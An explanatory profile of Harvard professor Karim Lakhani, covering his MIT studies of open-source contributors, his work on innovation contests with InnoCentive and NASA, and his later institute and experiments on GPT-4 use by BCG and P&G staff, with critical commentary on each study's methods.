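# Karim Lakhani: a career from open-source research at MIT to Harvard's institute for AI in business

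## What did Lakhani do before Harvard, and what did his MIT research find?

Karim R. Lakhani is a professor at Harvard Business School who studies how people outside an organisation come to solve its technical problems and, more recently, how companies use artificial intelligence. He has studied both strangers on the internet and AI as alternatives to a company's own experts, often using data from the companies that were trying them.

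### From McMaster to MIT

Lakhani earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and management at McMaster University in Canada in 1993, according to the title page of his MIT thesis, *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems* (2006). He worked in sales, marketing and new product development at GE Healthcare, General Electric's medical business, according to Harvard's biography page, *Karim Lakhani*. He earned a master's degree in technology and policy at MIT in 1999. By May 2000 he was a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the strategy firm whose staff much later took part in one of his experiments on AI.

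Lakhani stayed on as a consultant at BCG when he entered the doctoral programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, an arrangement he called unconventional. A BCG colleague co-authored one of his main studies, and BCG helped pay for another. MIT awarded him the doctorate in February 2006. He also lectured in Sloan's Technology, Innovation and Entrepreneurship group before he went to Harvard.

In his thesis, Lakhani credits Eric von Hippel, a professor of innovation management at Sloan who became his supervisor, as the reason he attempted a PhD. Von Hippel's central idea is user innovation, which holds that the people who use a product, and not only its makers, develop many of the improvements to it. In a study of scientific instruments that Lakhani cites, users developed 44% of the innovations, including most of those that let an instrument do something new. Manufacturers mostly made existing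 functions more convenient or reliable. Von Hippel's explanation is that knowledge of a need is "sticky", meaning hard to pass on. A scientist who needs an instrument to do something unusual may find it easier to modify the instrument than to explain the need to its maker.

### Why would anyone give the work away?

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share, looked like user innovation without the manufacturer. Volunteers often write it. By early 2000 the open-source program Apache, which sends web pages to people's browsers, ran more than 60% of the web's 8 million sites, despite competition from Microsoft and Netscape. Lakhani came to treat such projects as distributed innovation, in which many people choose their own tasks and mostly work outside the organisation that benefits. It remained to be explained why skilled people would give the work away and how anyone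 coordinated it.

The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole had proposed that programmers contribute to open source projects when the benefits exceed the costs. The benefits include better jobs later, since good public code advertises its author. Von Hippel argued that programmers contribute because they need the software themselves. Lakhani and von Hippel (2003), in *How open source software works*, tested these explanations on the task where they seemed weakest, answering other users' questions, which brings little fame. The developers of the Apache web server offered no official support and sent users to a public forum on Usenet, an early internet message system. Lakhani and von Hippel used the forum's records for 1996 to 1999. Then, for four and a half months from October 1999, they used a computer to monitor the forum and e-mail a questionnaire to people as they posted.

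In their working paper of May 2000, the two reported that 11,511 people posted on the forum over the four years. Of these, 8,981 asked questions and 4,902 answered them, and the hundred busiest helpers wrote about half of all the answers. Most helpers already knew the solution, and most spent five minutes or less writing it down. Reading through the forum to find questions they could answer took much longer, about 80 hours a year for frequent helpers. But helpers said that they read the forum mainly to learn from other people's problems. If that reading counts as study, only the few minutes spent typing an answer remain to be explained. In their 2003 article, the two reported that 98% of helpers' effort brought them direct learning.

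That figure depends on helpers having accurately reported why they read. Only 336 of the 1,709 people who received the questionnaire gave usable replies, and Lakhani and von Hippel distrusted some of the answers. Helpers rated returning a favour among their strongest motives, yet nearly 97% did not know the person they had helped, and only about a fifth of posters had both asked and answered questions.

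Lakhani studied the main job, writing code, with Robert Wolf of BCG. For their 2003 paper, *Why Hackers Do What They Do* ("hacker" is the programmers' own word for an enthusiast), they surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects. They recruited the developers through SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source projects, in two rounds in October 2001 and April 2002. About a third of the people they wrote to replied. Each developer could pick up to three reasons for working on a particular project.

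| Reason for contributing (% choosing it) | All | Volunteers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7 | 37.0 | 18.9 |
| Feels an obligation, as a user of open-source software | 28.6 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
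| To enhance professional status | 17.5 | 13.9 | 22.8 |
| To enhance reputation among open-source developers | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

Across both kinds of need, 58.7% of developers wanted the software for themselves, which was von Hippel's explanation. Reputation, which the economists had emphasized, came near the bottom. About 40% of respondents counted as paid, either because they received money directly or because a supervisor knew they worked on the project during office hours, so the popular picture of an all-volunteer movement was already out of date.

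Besides asking developers for their reasons, Lakhani and Wolf looked at what predicted the hours they spent on a project. The strongest predictor was how creative developers felt while working on it, which had nearly twice the effect of being paid. More than 61% said the project was at least as creative as anything they had ever done. Paid developers who felt creative did not work shorter hours, although psychologists had found in experiments that outside rewards tend to reduce people's enjoyment of a task.

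The evidence for this result is limited. Lakhani and Wolf's model explained 18% of the variation in hours, and it does not show whether feeling creative makes people work longer or the reverse. A quarter of the developers had spent no time on the project in the previous week. Because the analysis used logarithms and zero has no logarithm, they replaced each zero with 0.00005 hours. That value is very far from one hour on a logarithmic scale, so the finding may depend more on whether developers worked at all that week than on how long they worked.

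The sociologist Kieran Healy attended a panel on contributors' motives at a Harvard Business School conference on open source in June 2003. In a blog post called *Open Source*, Healy (2003) granted that the panel had good data but doubted that it was productive to frame the problem around why individuals volunteer, as if cooperation were "a weird social anomaly". *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), a survey of 242 contributors that revisited Lakhani and Wolf's questions, found that motives had changed as open source matured.

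The 2003 survey became a chapter in *Perspectives on Free and Open Source Software* (2005), an MIT Press book that Lakhani edited with Joseph Feller, Brian Fitzgerald and Scott Hissam. It also supplied the data for the third essay in his thesis, on what drives core developers. The other two essays are about people outside the core.

### The core and the periphery

Three MIT professors sat on Lakhani's thesis committee: von Hippel as chair, Tom Allen, who had studied how technical knowledge moves through organisations, and Wanda Orlikowski, a scholar of information technology at work. In the essay on how a software project works, Lakhani defines the core as the people with full rights to change its official code, and the periphery as all other participants. In the essay on company research, the periphery is a very different group, people outside the company, though they too are not in charge.

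Earlier studies of open-source projects had found that a small core of people writes most of the code and dominates the discussion, which suggested that people outside the core mostly watch. To test this, Lakhani studied one project, the database program PostgreSQL, over the year from November 2002. He traced 241 features back through 2,402 code changes and 20,129 e-mails among 798 people to identify who had raised the need for each feature, who had suggested a solution and who had written the code.

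Core members wrote slightly more of the features than peripheral members, 132 against 109, but the two groups wrote different kinds. Peripheral members wrote 44 of the 71 features that let the software do something new, while core members wrote 105 of the 170 that made it perform better. Peripheral members also prompted the work on 70% of the features, whoever ended up writing them. Von Hippel had found a similar split between users and manufacturers of instruments, and Lakhani explains his the same way. Peripheral members run the software in situations that core members have never met, and they usually write code to fix their own problems.

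In the essay, Lakhani also identified six working habits that let strangers build one program together without a manager. For instance, they post problems and half-finished work where everyone can see it, keep searchable archives of old discussions, choose their own tasks, and settle disputes by testing claims rather than by asking who made them. The essay covers one successful project, PostgreSQL, over one year, and relies on the release notes for authorship. It shows that the habits and the success went together in that project, but one case cannot show whether failed projects had the same habits.

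### Sending problems to strangers

Allen had urged Lakhani to generalise beyond open source, and the first essay in the thesis applies the idea to corporate laboratories. A laboratory with a hard problem usually starts from what its own people know, which works well for familiar problems and badly for new ones. Lakhani named the opposite approach "broadcast search". The laboratory stops trying to solve the problem, describes it in terms outsiders can follow, announces it as widely as possible with a reward, and chooses among the solutions it receives. His historical model was the British longitude prize of 1714. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could determine a ship's position, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

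InnoCentive, which the drug company Eli Lilly started in 2001, sold broadcast search as a service. Lakhani and Lars Bo Jeppesen of Copenhagen Business School obtained its records on 166 problems from 26 firms in ten countries. Lakhani was at Harvard by the time they published their analysis, *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010). The article discloses that he had joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after the analysis was complete.

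For each problem, a company's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote two or three pages describing it and setting out the test of success, a deadline and a prize, which averaged just under $30,000. Anyone could register as a solver, and up to 80,000 people did. They saw a summary, and to read the rest they had to accept terms on confidentiality and on handing over the rights to a winning solution. Solvers did not know who else was competing, and the company judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. A typical problem drew about 240 readers and ten solutions.

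The companies declared 49 of the 166 problems solved, or 29.5%. Most of these firms had already tried to solve the problems themselves, some for years, so the low rate is less of a failure than it would be in ordinary laboratory work. According to the thesis, problems were more likely to be solved when they attracted specialists whose interests differed.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 people who had submitted a solution and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked each person to rate the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). The further outside their field people placed the problem, the more likely they were to have won, by about 3.3% for each step. The proposed explanation is that an outsider may already have the answer. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had built on solutions that they or others had developed before.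 In one case, a protein crystallographer used the ordinary methods of her field to settle a toxicology question that the company and its consultants had failed to answer. In the thesis, wanting the prize money and enjoying the problem were both associated with winning, and enjoyment, which had also mattered in open source, had the stronger effect.

Women also did better than men, by a wide margin in the survey, where 7 of the 32 women had won. The authors interpret this as a second kind of outsider advantage, because science has tended to keep women out of its inner circles. The gap is smaller among everyone who submitted, including those who did not answer the survey. By the article's counts, about 8% of the women and a little under 6% of the men in that larger group won.

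The finding about distance is suggestive but easy to overstate. Its statistical significance is borderline, and it is no longer significant when solvers who had worked in teams are excluded. It also relies on solvers' own ratings of their distance from the problem, which they gave after the contest. A cruder measure, whether the problem's discipline was among the interests a solver had listed when registering, did not predict winning.

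The larger difficulty is that solvers chose which problems to enter. A chemist who reads a biology problem and has nothing to offer doesn't submit, and so never appears in the data. Those who do submit have usually spotted something, so the distant solvers in the study are a select group, and they may have succeeded because of what they spotted rather than because they were distant. Jeppesen and Lakhani corrected for the choice to submit with a model that first estimates who enters and then who wins. But they knew how distant people felt from a problem only for those who had submitted and answered the survey, so the model could not use distance, the variable that matters most, to estimate who enters. They warn against stretching the result, and suspect that beyond some point more distance would hurt. The study supports opening chemistry problems to outsiders, so that the rare physicist with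 an answer can submit it, but not assigning them to randomly chosen physicists. Learning what causes good solutions would require setting the terms of a contest and varying them, which Lakhani was able to do once he began running contests for NASA.

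## How did he build the NASA Tournament Lab and the Laboratory for Innovation Science?

Lakhani joined Harvard Business School as an assistant professor in 2006, according to Internet-in-a-Box's *Karim R. Lakhani*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. The dates of his later titles are approximate. By March 2014 he was Lumry Family Associate Professor, the title that the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for internet research, used when he spoke there. Harvard Magazine's *What Drives Successful Crowdsourcing?* describes him as professor of business administration in December 2016, while the Wikipedia copy dates that promotion to 2017. He later became Charles Edward Wilson Professor. An undated Harvard page gives him that title and lists him as co-director of the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH), so he held the chair at some point after the lab opened in 2017. By March 2023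 he was the Dorothy and Michael Hintze Professor.

### A medical kit for astronauts

Lakhani's work for NASA began when he was teaching a case study on crowdsourcing, the practice of giving a task to a large group of outsiders, in one of the school's courses for executives. NASA's chief medical officer, who was taking the course, asked whether a contest could help the agency. Lakhani asked for a test case.

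NASA wanted a better way to choose the contents of astronauts' medical kits. The kit holds the only medical supplies the crew will have on a mission, and its weight and volume are strictly limited. A well-chosen kit reduces the risk that illness or injury will force the crew to abandon the mission. NASA had an algorithm for choosing the contents, and its simulated data on medical emergencies let a computer score any algorithm a contestant submitted.

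Lakhani put the problem on TopCoder, a company founded in 2001 whose members compete online to write software, with $25,000 in prizes. Accounts agree that NASA adopted the winning algorithm but differ on the contest's length, participation and results. In his talk slides, *Using Contests to Stimulate Innovation*, Lakhani reported a ten-day contest with 439 participants and 5,994 submissions. The winning program took 30 seconds to do what had taken NASA's best program three hours. In January 2012 the government news site Route Fifty reported 516 coders, 549 submissions over two weeks, and a threefold improvement. The two accounts may describe different rounds or measure different things, such as the program's speed and the quality of the kit it chose.

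Route Fifty also reported that the coders competed in groups of about 20, and that the top five in each group shared $1,000, with $500 for first place and $75 for fifth. The 516 coders would have formed about 26 groups, which is consistent with the $25,000 total. Harvard provided the prize money and NASA wrote the specifications.

### Ordering software from strangers

NASA announced the NASA Tournament Lab (NTL) on 13 October 2010. Jason Crusan, NASA's chief technologist for space operations, had created it through a contract with TopCoder and Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, according to the White House's *NASA Tournament Lab*. Lakhani directed the lab, which was housed at the institute. Kevin Boudreau, a London Business School economist who studied competition on online platforms, became the lab's chief economist.

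LISH's web pages give different start dates for the lab. Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard's *History & Evolution* (2025) gives 2009, while its *NASA Tournament Lab* (2025) gives 2010, as NASA does. The earlier date may refer to the trial contests. According to the announcement, which Cowing (2013) reprinted in *NASA Establishes Tournament Lab For Software Developers*, Lakhani and Boudreau had already run three experimental contests, using problems from Harvard Medical School and NASA's life-sciences division.

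The lab had no programmers of its own. When a NASA researcher requested a solution to a difficult computing problem, the lab turned the problem into a contest, which TopCoder ran. The contests were open to all of TopCoder's members, who numbered more than 320,000 by early 2012. NASA got working software, and the programmers got experience, some recognition and, if they placed well, cash. Harvard got data on how contests turn out under different rules, which Lakhani had lacked when he studied InnoCentive's records.

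One early contest was for software that finds craters in pictures of the Moon. Volunteers on a website called Moon Zoo had been marking craters by hand, and Crusan told Route Fifty that this had worked well for 200,000 images. But NASA had more than 2 billion. The contestants used the volunteers' markings to build and test their programs, and sent in 310 submissions in two weeks. The resulting software identified craters with about 75% accuracy, which NASA treated as a starting point for its own work. Other agencies soon used the lab too. The US Patent and Trademark Office offered $50,000 for software to recognise and classify the images in 7 million patents.

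In its announcement, NASA promised finished software for less than the price of hiring a developer. Fifteen months later, Crusan said the lab seemed to produce good software quickly and cheaply, but that "we can't empirically say that yet", because NASA was still gathering data for a comparison.

### How many people should enter?

In an innovation contest, people attempt the same problem and the best solutions win prizes. The organizer has to decide how many people to let in, and economists had mostly advised keeping the number small. A lone entrant has nobody to beat, so some competition increases effort. But each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to work hard. In some models the ideal number of contestants is two.

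People who run contests have often let anyone enter. When Florence wanted a dome for its cathedral in 1418, it invited proposals from anyone, and after more than a year of deliberation it chose the design of Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. The argument for an open contest is that the sponsor needs only one good solution, however bad the others are.

To see how much extra entrants can help, suppose the quality of each entry is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and independent of the other entries. The probability that all *n* entries fall below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the expected quality of the best entry is the integral of 1 − *x*ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column repeats the calculation for a routine problem, on which every entry falls between 0.4 and 0.6.

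| Number of entries | Expected best, entries between 0 and 1 | Expected best, entries between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.598 |

Adding entrants to a contest improves the expected best entry but not the average one. The gains shrink quickly as the field grows, and the calculation so far ignores effort. Going from 9 entrants to 19 raises the expected best from 0.90 to 0.95. If the larger field discourages people enough to make every entry worth 6% less, the expected best drops to about 0.89, and the sponsor would have done better without the extra ten. On the routine problem, a loss of only 2% would cancel the gain.

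Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, had put both effects into one mathematical model. TopCoder's records were unusually good for testing whether either effect was large enough to matter in practice. TopCoder often ran several contests on the same problem at the same time, with different numbers of competitors in each. It also kept a score for every entry and a measure of every competitor's skill.

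Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 of these contests, covering 645 problems. They found both effects, which were similar in size. With more competitors, scores fell across the whole range of entries. The best score fell less than the others, as would be expected if each extra entrant adds a chance of an exceptional entry.

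Which effect was larger depended on how uncertain the problem was. Boudreau and his co-authors measured uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge a problem drew on, reasoning that a problem within a single field usually has an established method for solving it. Extra competitors made the best score worse on the less uncertain problems and better on the most uncertain ones, as the arithmetic above predicts. The data also showed an effect the arithmetic does not predict, which is that extra rivals discouraged people less when the problem was uncertain, perhaps because it was harder to guess who would win.

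So the economists' advice was right for many problems, and Lakhani told Route Fifty that it was right most of the time. But a sponsor has to judge how uncertain a problem is before anyone has solved it, which is difficult in practice. Counting fields of knowledge is a reasonable guide for algorithm puzzles but may be a poor one for other work. The scores are also only indirect evidence of how hard people tried.

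### A genomics problem without the biology

The best-documented early contest came from Harvard Medical School. In *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues (2013) asked whether people with no training in biology could improve software that biologists relied on.

The problem concerns antibody genes, which immune cells assemble from a stock of shorter segments, picking one of each type and adding random changes where the segments join. For one part of the human antibody, fewer than 100 segments can produce about 10³⁰ different molecules. To understand a patient's antibodies, researchers must work out which segments went into each gene, which is hard because the segments are short and mutations alter them.

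The organisers removed the biology from the problem before posting it. The problem described 100,000 strings of letters, each made by joining three shorter strings, one from each of three known sets, with some letters added, deleted or changed. Contestants had to write a program that recovered the three originals. The score combined accuracy and speed. Contestants practised on one set of test data. The organisers used a second, hidden set to score entries during the contest and a third, also hidden, for the final ranking, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to data they had already been scored on.

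The contest ran on TopCoder for two weeks with a prize pool of $6,000. It drew 733 participants, 122 of whom submitted a total of 654 versions of code. The submitters came from 69 countries. A little under half were professionals and the rest were students, and none was a computational biologist.

The researchers compared the entries with MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and idAb, a program that one of them, Ramy Arnaout, had written for this task. MegaBLAST identified 72% of the segments correctly and idAb 77%. Thirty contestants beat MegaBLAST's accuracy, and sixteen of them also beat idAb's. Eight reached 80%, close to the maximum possible, since some mutations destroy the information needed to identify a segment. The gain in speed was much larger. On a million sequences, MegaBLAST took more than four hours and idAb took 47 minutes, while the three fastest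 entries took 16 seconds.

These are impressive results for $6,000, with some qualifications. The test sequences were simulated, though from real segments and realistic mutation rates. MegaBLAST is a weak benchmark because it wasn't designed for this problem. idAb is a fairer comparison, and the contestants beat it by a few points on accuracy and by a factor of 178 on speed. TopCoder also had an interest in the outcome. Lakhani and colleagues disclosed that one of the paper's authors worked for the company and another was its paid consultant when the contest took place.

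Three computer scientists read all the submitted code and found ten basic techniques in 89 different combinations. Entries that combined more techniques tended to score higher. These results partly support the idea that a contest is a way to explore many approaches at once, although better programmers may simply know more techniques.

### What the losers paid

The $6,000 in prizes covered only part of the cost of the genomics contest. The 122 people who submitted code reported spending 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, so the prizes came to about $2.24 an hour. At $20 an hour, their work would have cost nearly $54,000, not counting any time spent by the 611 people who signed up but submitted nothing. In the medical-kit contest, which had five prizes for each group of about 20, roughly three-quarters of the coders earned nothing.

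Lakhani said in his slides that a company developing something itself has to find the right people, pay them and "pray for performance", whereas a contest sponsor pays for performance. This shifts the sponsor's risk to the contestants, most of whom work for nothing so that the sponsor can choose the best result.

Whether that is a bad deal for contestants depends on why they enter. Lakhani told Harvard Magazine that some people want money or a better professional profile, some enjoy the problem, and some like to be part of something larger than themselves. He had found similar motives among open-source programmers, but a volunteer who improves PostgreSQL can use the improved program whatever happens, while a contestant who writes a losing program for packing a space medical kit has no use for the code. In TopCoder's contests, the customer gets the rights to the winning entry. TopCoder's president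 said that one member had won $1 million in seven years, but that is little evidence of what a typical member earns.

The prize money also doesn't cover the work of preparing a contest, which is often the hard part. Lakhani said that "cure cancer" is too broad a problem, but a question about how one enzyme behaves in one process might work. For the software contests, someone also had to build test data without accidental patterns, because contestants would find and exploit them. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes a later contest to speed up PLINK, a genetics program of about 98,000 lines. The organisers extracted the one function they wanted to improve, described its task in general mathematical terms, and required answers within 0.1% of the original program's.

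Contests therefore suit problems that an expert can state precisely and a computer can score, and where nobody knows which approach will work best. They also need people willing to enter. *Changing the rules of the game*, an article about games and contests in research, uses the genomics contest as an example and describes its appeal to TopCoder's existing community as crucial. A laboratory that posted the same puzzle on its own website might have had far fewer than 122 submissions. Lakhani thought contests still needed experts to define the problem, decide how to judge the answers and put the winning one to use.

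### When experts have to do the judging

Many problems can't be scored automatically. Universities and funding agencies, for example, ask experts to judge research proposals, and the experts often disagree. Eva Guinan, a Harvard Medical School professor who had helped lead the genomics contest, worked with Lakhani, Boudreau and Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University to find out what affects the experts' scores.

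They did this with a field experiment, which randomly assigns people to different conditions while they do real or realistic work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) took over part of a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine diseases, which affect the body's hormones. It received 150, and the best twelve won $2,500 each and a better chance at $1 million in research grants. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

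The researchers measured how far an evaluator's expertise was from a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's published papers. Medical librarians had already assigned standard keywords to the papers, and a professional librarian did the same for the proposals. A greater overlap meant that the evaluator's expertise was closer to the proposal.

Closer experts gave lower scores, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant evaluators. That gap is large, since scores typically varied by 1.7 points after the researchers allowed for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Proposals were assigned at random, so the closer experts cannot have received worse ones on average, and the distance itself must have affected the scores. The researchers think experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. If the school had relied only on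 the closest experts, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

The most novel fifth of proposals also received lower scores, although a little novelty helped. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about distance because the researchers could randomly assign evaluators to proposals, but not novelty. They also had the background information they needed for only 689 of the scores. They tried to account for other differences between proposals, but acknowledge that highly novel ideas may actually be worse on average.

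If the result does reflect a bias, it is a problem for contests with human judges. These contests let in many contestants to find an exceptional entry, but judges may mark such an entry down because it is unusual. Averaging more opinions would not help if most judges lean the same way. The TopCoder contests mostly avoided this problem by using tests to score the programs.

### From NASA's lab to Harvard's

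The NASA Tournament Lab became the Crowd Innovation Lab in 2012, according to LISH's history page, although Harvard Magazine was still using both names in late 2016. By then the lab had run hundreds of contests on TopCoder, including ones to detect solar flares and count asteroids, and almost all had produced code that NASA could use. The US Agency for International Development had asked for a more ambitious algorithm, one that could predict atrocities. Lakhani's group held one contest to find suitable data and another to make predictions from it, and people were still modifying the resulting algorithm at the end of 2016.

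In 2017 Lakhani founded LISH as a university-wide research programme with three research areas. The first, crowdsourcing and open innovation, continued the contest work, and LISH kept helping NASA with its competitions. The second, the science of science, studies how research itself works, including questions like those in the experiment with Guinan. The third was data science and AI development. In 2022 LISH became part of the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (D^3), which Lakhani co-founded.

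## How did he turn to AI and co-found the Digital Data Design Institute?

Some software from Lakhani's contests, such as the programs that found craters on the Moon, did the kind of pattern recognition that companies were starting to sell as AI. He began studying AI in business with Marco Iansiti, a Harvard Business School professor who had trained as a physicist. Iansiti chaired the school's programme on digital business, the Digital Initiative.

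The two men created the course Digital Innovation and Transformation, according to Coursalytics' *Marco Iansiti*. Lakhani also co-founded and co-chaired the Harvard Business Analytics Program, an online programme that teaches mid-career executives from many fields to work with data. Harvard describes it as university-wide, so it reached beyond the business school, as LISH did.

### Why software might remove a firm's limits

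In *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), Iansiti and Lakhani argue that a firm with software and data at its core escapes three old limits on scale (how many customers it can serve), scope (the range of things it can offer them) and learning (how fast it improves).

At some point, growth makes a traditional bank harder to run. An employee approves each loan, so more customers require more staff and more managers to supervise them. Departments keep separate records, so insurance sales staff know little of what payments staff have learned.

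A program that approves loans can handle another million applications at little extra cost. If the firm keeps its data in one place, it can use payment records to enter lending and then insurance. Each transaction also adds data, which can improve the program's predictions. Employees design and supervise the system but no longer handle each case. Iansiti and Lakhani call this arrangement an "AI factory". It consists of a pipeline that collects and cleans data, algorithms that make predictions from it, a way to test changes on some customers, and computing infrastructure. Ordinary statistical prediction is enough to run one, and the book came out nearly three years before ChatGPT.

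Their best-known example is Ant Financial, the Chinese company that grew out of the payment service Alipay. They reported that Ant served more than ten times as many customers as the largest American banks, with less than a tenth of the employees. Ant used customers' transaction data to approve small loans without a loan officer, and it sold investments and insurance to the same people.

The comparison somewhat favors Ant, because a customer who pays for lunch with an app needs less from a company than one with a mortgage. Removing a firm's internal limits also leaves the external ones in place. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant's stock-market listing, partly because of how it lent money. The book explains persuasively why such companies can grow so fast, but it relies mostly on cases of successful firms. It could not show what happens when an ordinary company gives AI to its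 existing staff, which Lakhani later tested in experiments.

### An institute made of labs

Srikant Datar became dean of Harvard Business School in January 2021 and consulted every faculty member about his plans. He then announced two new institutes, according to ApplyPoint's *Harvard Business School Sets a New Agenda*, a summary of his interview with Harvard Magazine. Debora Spar would lead one on business and society, and Lakhani would lead the other, then known as "D3", which would combine digital technology, data science and AI with design thinking. Datar saw the two as parts of a whole because he thought technology causes division and economic harm when it gets out of step with people.

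By its own account, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard began in the spring of 2022 with a group of business-school faculty who wondered what would happen if management scholars and data scientists shared one lab. The account does not name them, but Harvard's biography of Lakhani lists him as co-founder and chair.

D^3 opened in the summer of 2022 with 12 labs, according to a Harvard University job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Fellow, Digital, Data, and Design Institute*. It later had 13. Professors lead the labs, which study subjects such as trustworthy AI, customers, retraining workers and the emotional effects of technology. The labs share what D^3 calls platforms, which support their research and pass the results on to students and companies. D^3 said it was copying successful digital companies, which build common platforms to innovate quickly. The founders thus organised the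 institute somewhat as Iansiti and Lakhani had advised firms to organise themselves.

LISH is now the institute's largest lab. Its stated subject has moved from contests to how firms use AI and organise themselves around it.

Jen Stave joined at the launch as founding director. She has a doctorate in political science and had been a senior vice president in financial services, where she ran AI and data-science work across several lines of business, according to Keystone's *Jen Stave*. She is now a partner at Keystone, a consulting firm that Iansiti co-founded. WBUR Festival's *Jen Stave*, a speaker's page from 2026, lists her at both Keystone and Harvard, while Keystone's page describes her Harvard job in the past tense.

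Companies provide part of the institute's funding. In May 2024, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2024) announced its first corporate partners, JPMorgan Chase and BCG, and a research partnership with Microsoft. Procter & Gamble (P&G) supported the institute through gifts to the business school from 2023 to 2025. Staff from BCG and P&G also took part in the two experiments that made Lakhani's work on AI widely known.

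### Consultants with GPT-4

A few months after ChatGPT's release, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, and his co-authors tested its successor model, GPT-4, on 758 BCG consultants. They made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The team included Edward McFowland III of Harvard, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of Warwick Business School, Katherine Kellogg of MIT and three people from BCG. Lakhani is listed last of the nine authors, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, though not in every field.

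Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, proposed that an uneven boundary separates the tasks AI does well from tasks that seem about as difficult but that it does badly. They chose one task on each side of this boundary and gave each to about half of the consultants. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their starting skill. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it.

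For the work inside the frontier, consultants imagined that they worked for a shoe company and had to invent a product for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments, planning a launch and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders, who did not know who had used AI, scored their answers much higher. The gain in quality was more than 40% in the working paper and averaged 32% in the journal version.

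Consultants who had done worse in the first exercise improved by 43% on their own earlier scores, and those who had done better improved by 17%. Many people have taken this to mean that AI narrows gaps in skill, though some of the difference would probably have appeared without AI, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

In the task outside the frontier, consultants advised a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the guide. On average, using AI made consultants 19 percentage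 points less likely to be right. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations higher, even when the answer was wrong.

The second result is easier to criticise because the researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would fail and people would mostly succeed. One problem chosen this way shows that such tasks existed and that AI could lead skilled people into a mistake, but not how often that happens in ordinary consulting. The researchers were open about the design, and wrote that they had found it hard to devise a problem on which consultants would consistently beat the model. This suggests that such problems were already uncommon among the short, self-contained ones that an experiment can use.

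Consultants also don't normally have to do their work entirely with AI or entirely without it, on a task that somebody else has picked. Someone who knows the tool well might have it write the press release but read the interviews themselves. The experiment measured how access to GPT-4 affected work on each kind of task, but not how well people can tell the two kinds apart.

The study appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, when GPT-4 was long out of date. Lu (2026), in *March-April 2026 Issue of Organization Science*, called it one of the most influential recent pieces on AI and work. The study's percentages apply to one model in the spring of 2023, and the problem GPT-4 failed on is little guide to where models fail in late 2026.

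### A teammate at Procter & Gamble

The BCG consultants had worked alone, but companies usually develop products in teams. Dell'Acqua led a second experiment to test whether AI could do some of what a human colleague does. His main collaborators were Charles Ayoubi of ESSEC Business School, Raffaella Sadun of Harvard and Lakhani. Lakhani's role is much clearer in this study. According to the contributions listed in Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), *The Cybernetic Teammate*, he helped set up the collaboration with P&G and design the experiment. He, Dell'Acqua and Ayoubi also oversaw the work and led the analysis and writing. Several co-authors provided access to P&G and helped run the experiment there.

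Between May and July 2024, P&G employees from baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care attended a one-day online workshop. They worked on real problems from their own business units, and those with the best proposals would get to present them to the unit's leaders. The researchers randomly assigned 791 people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, since P&G normally starts new products with small teams like this.

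The AI was GPT-4, except in the July workshop, which used its successor, GPT-4o. People given the AI also had an hour's training in using it. Everyone had to propose five ideas, choose one and develop it. Expert judges scored the 550 finished proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how anyone had worked. On average, more than three judges scored each proposal.

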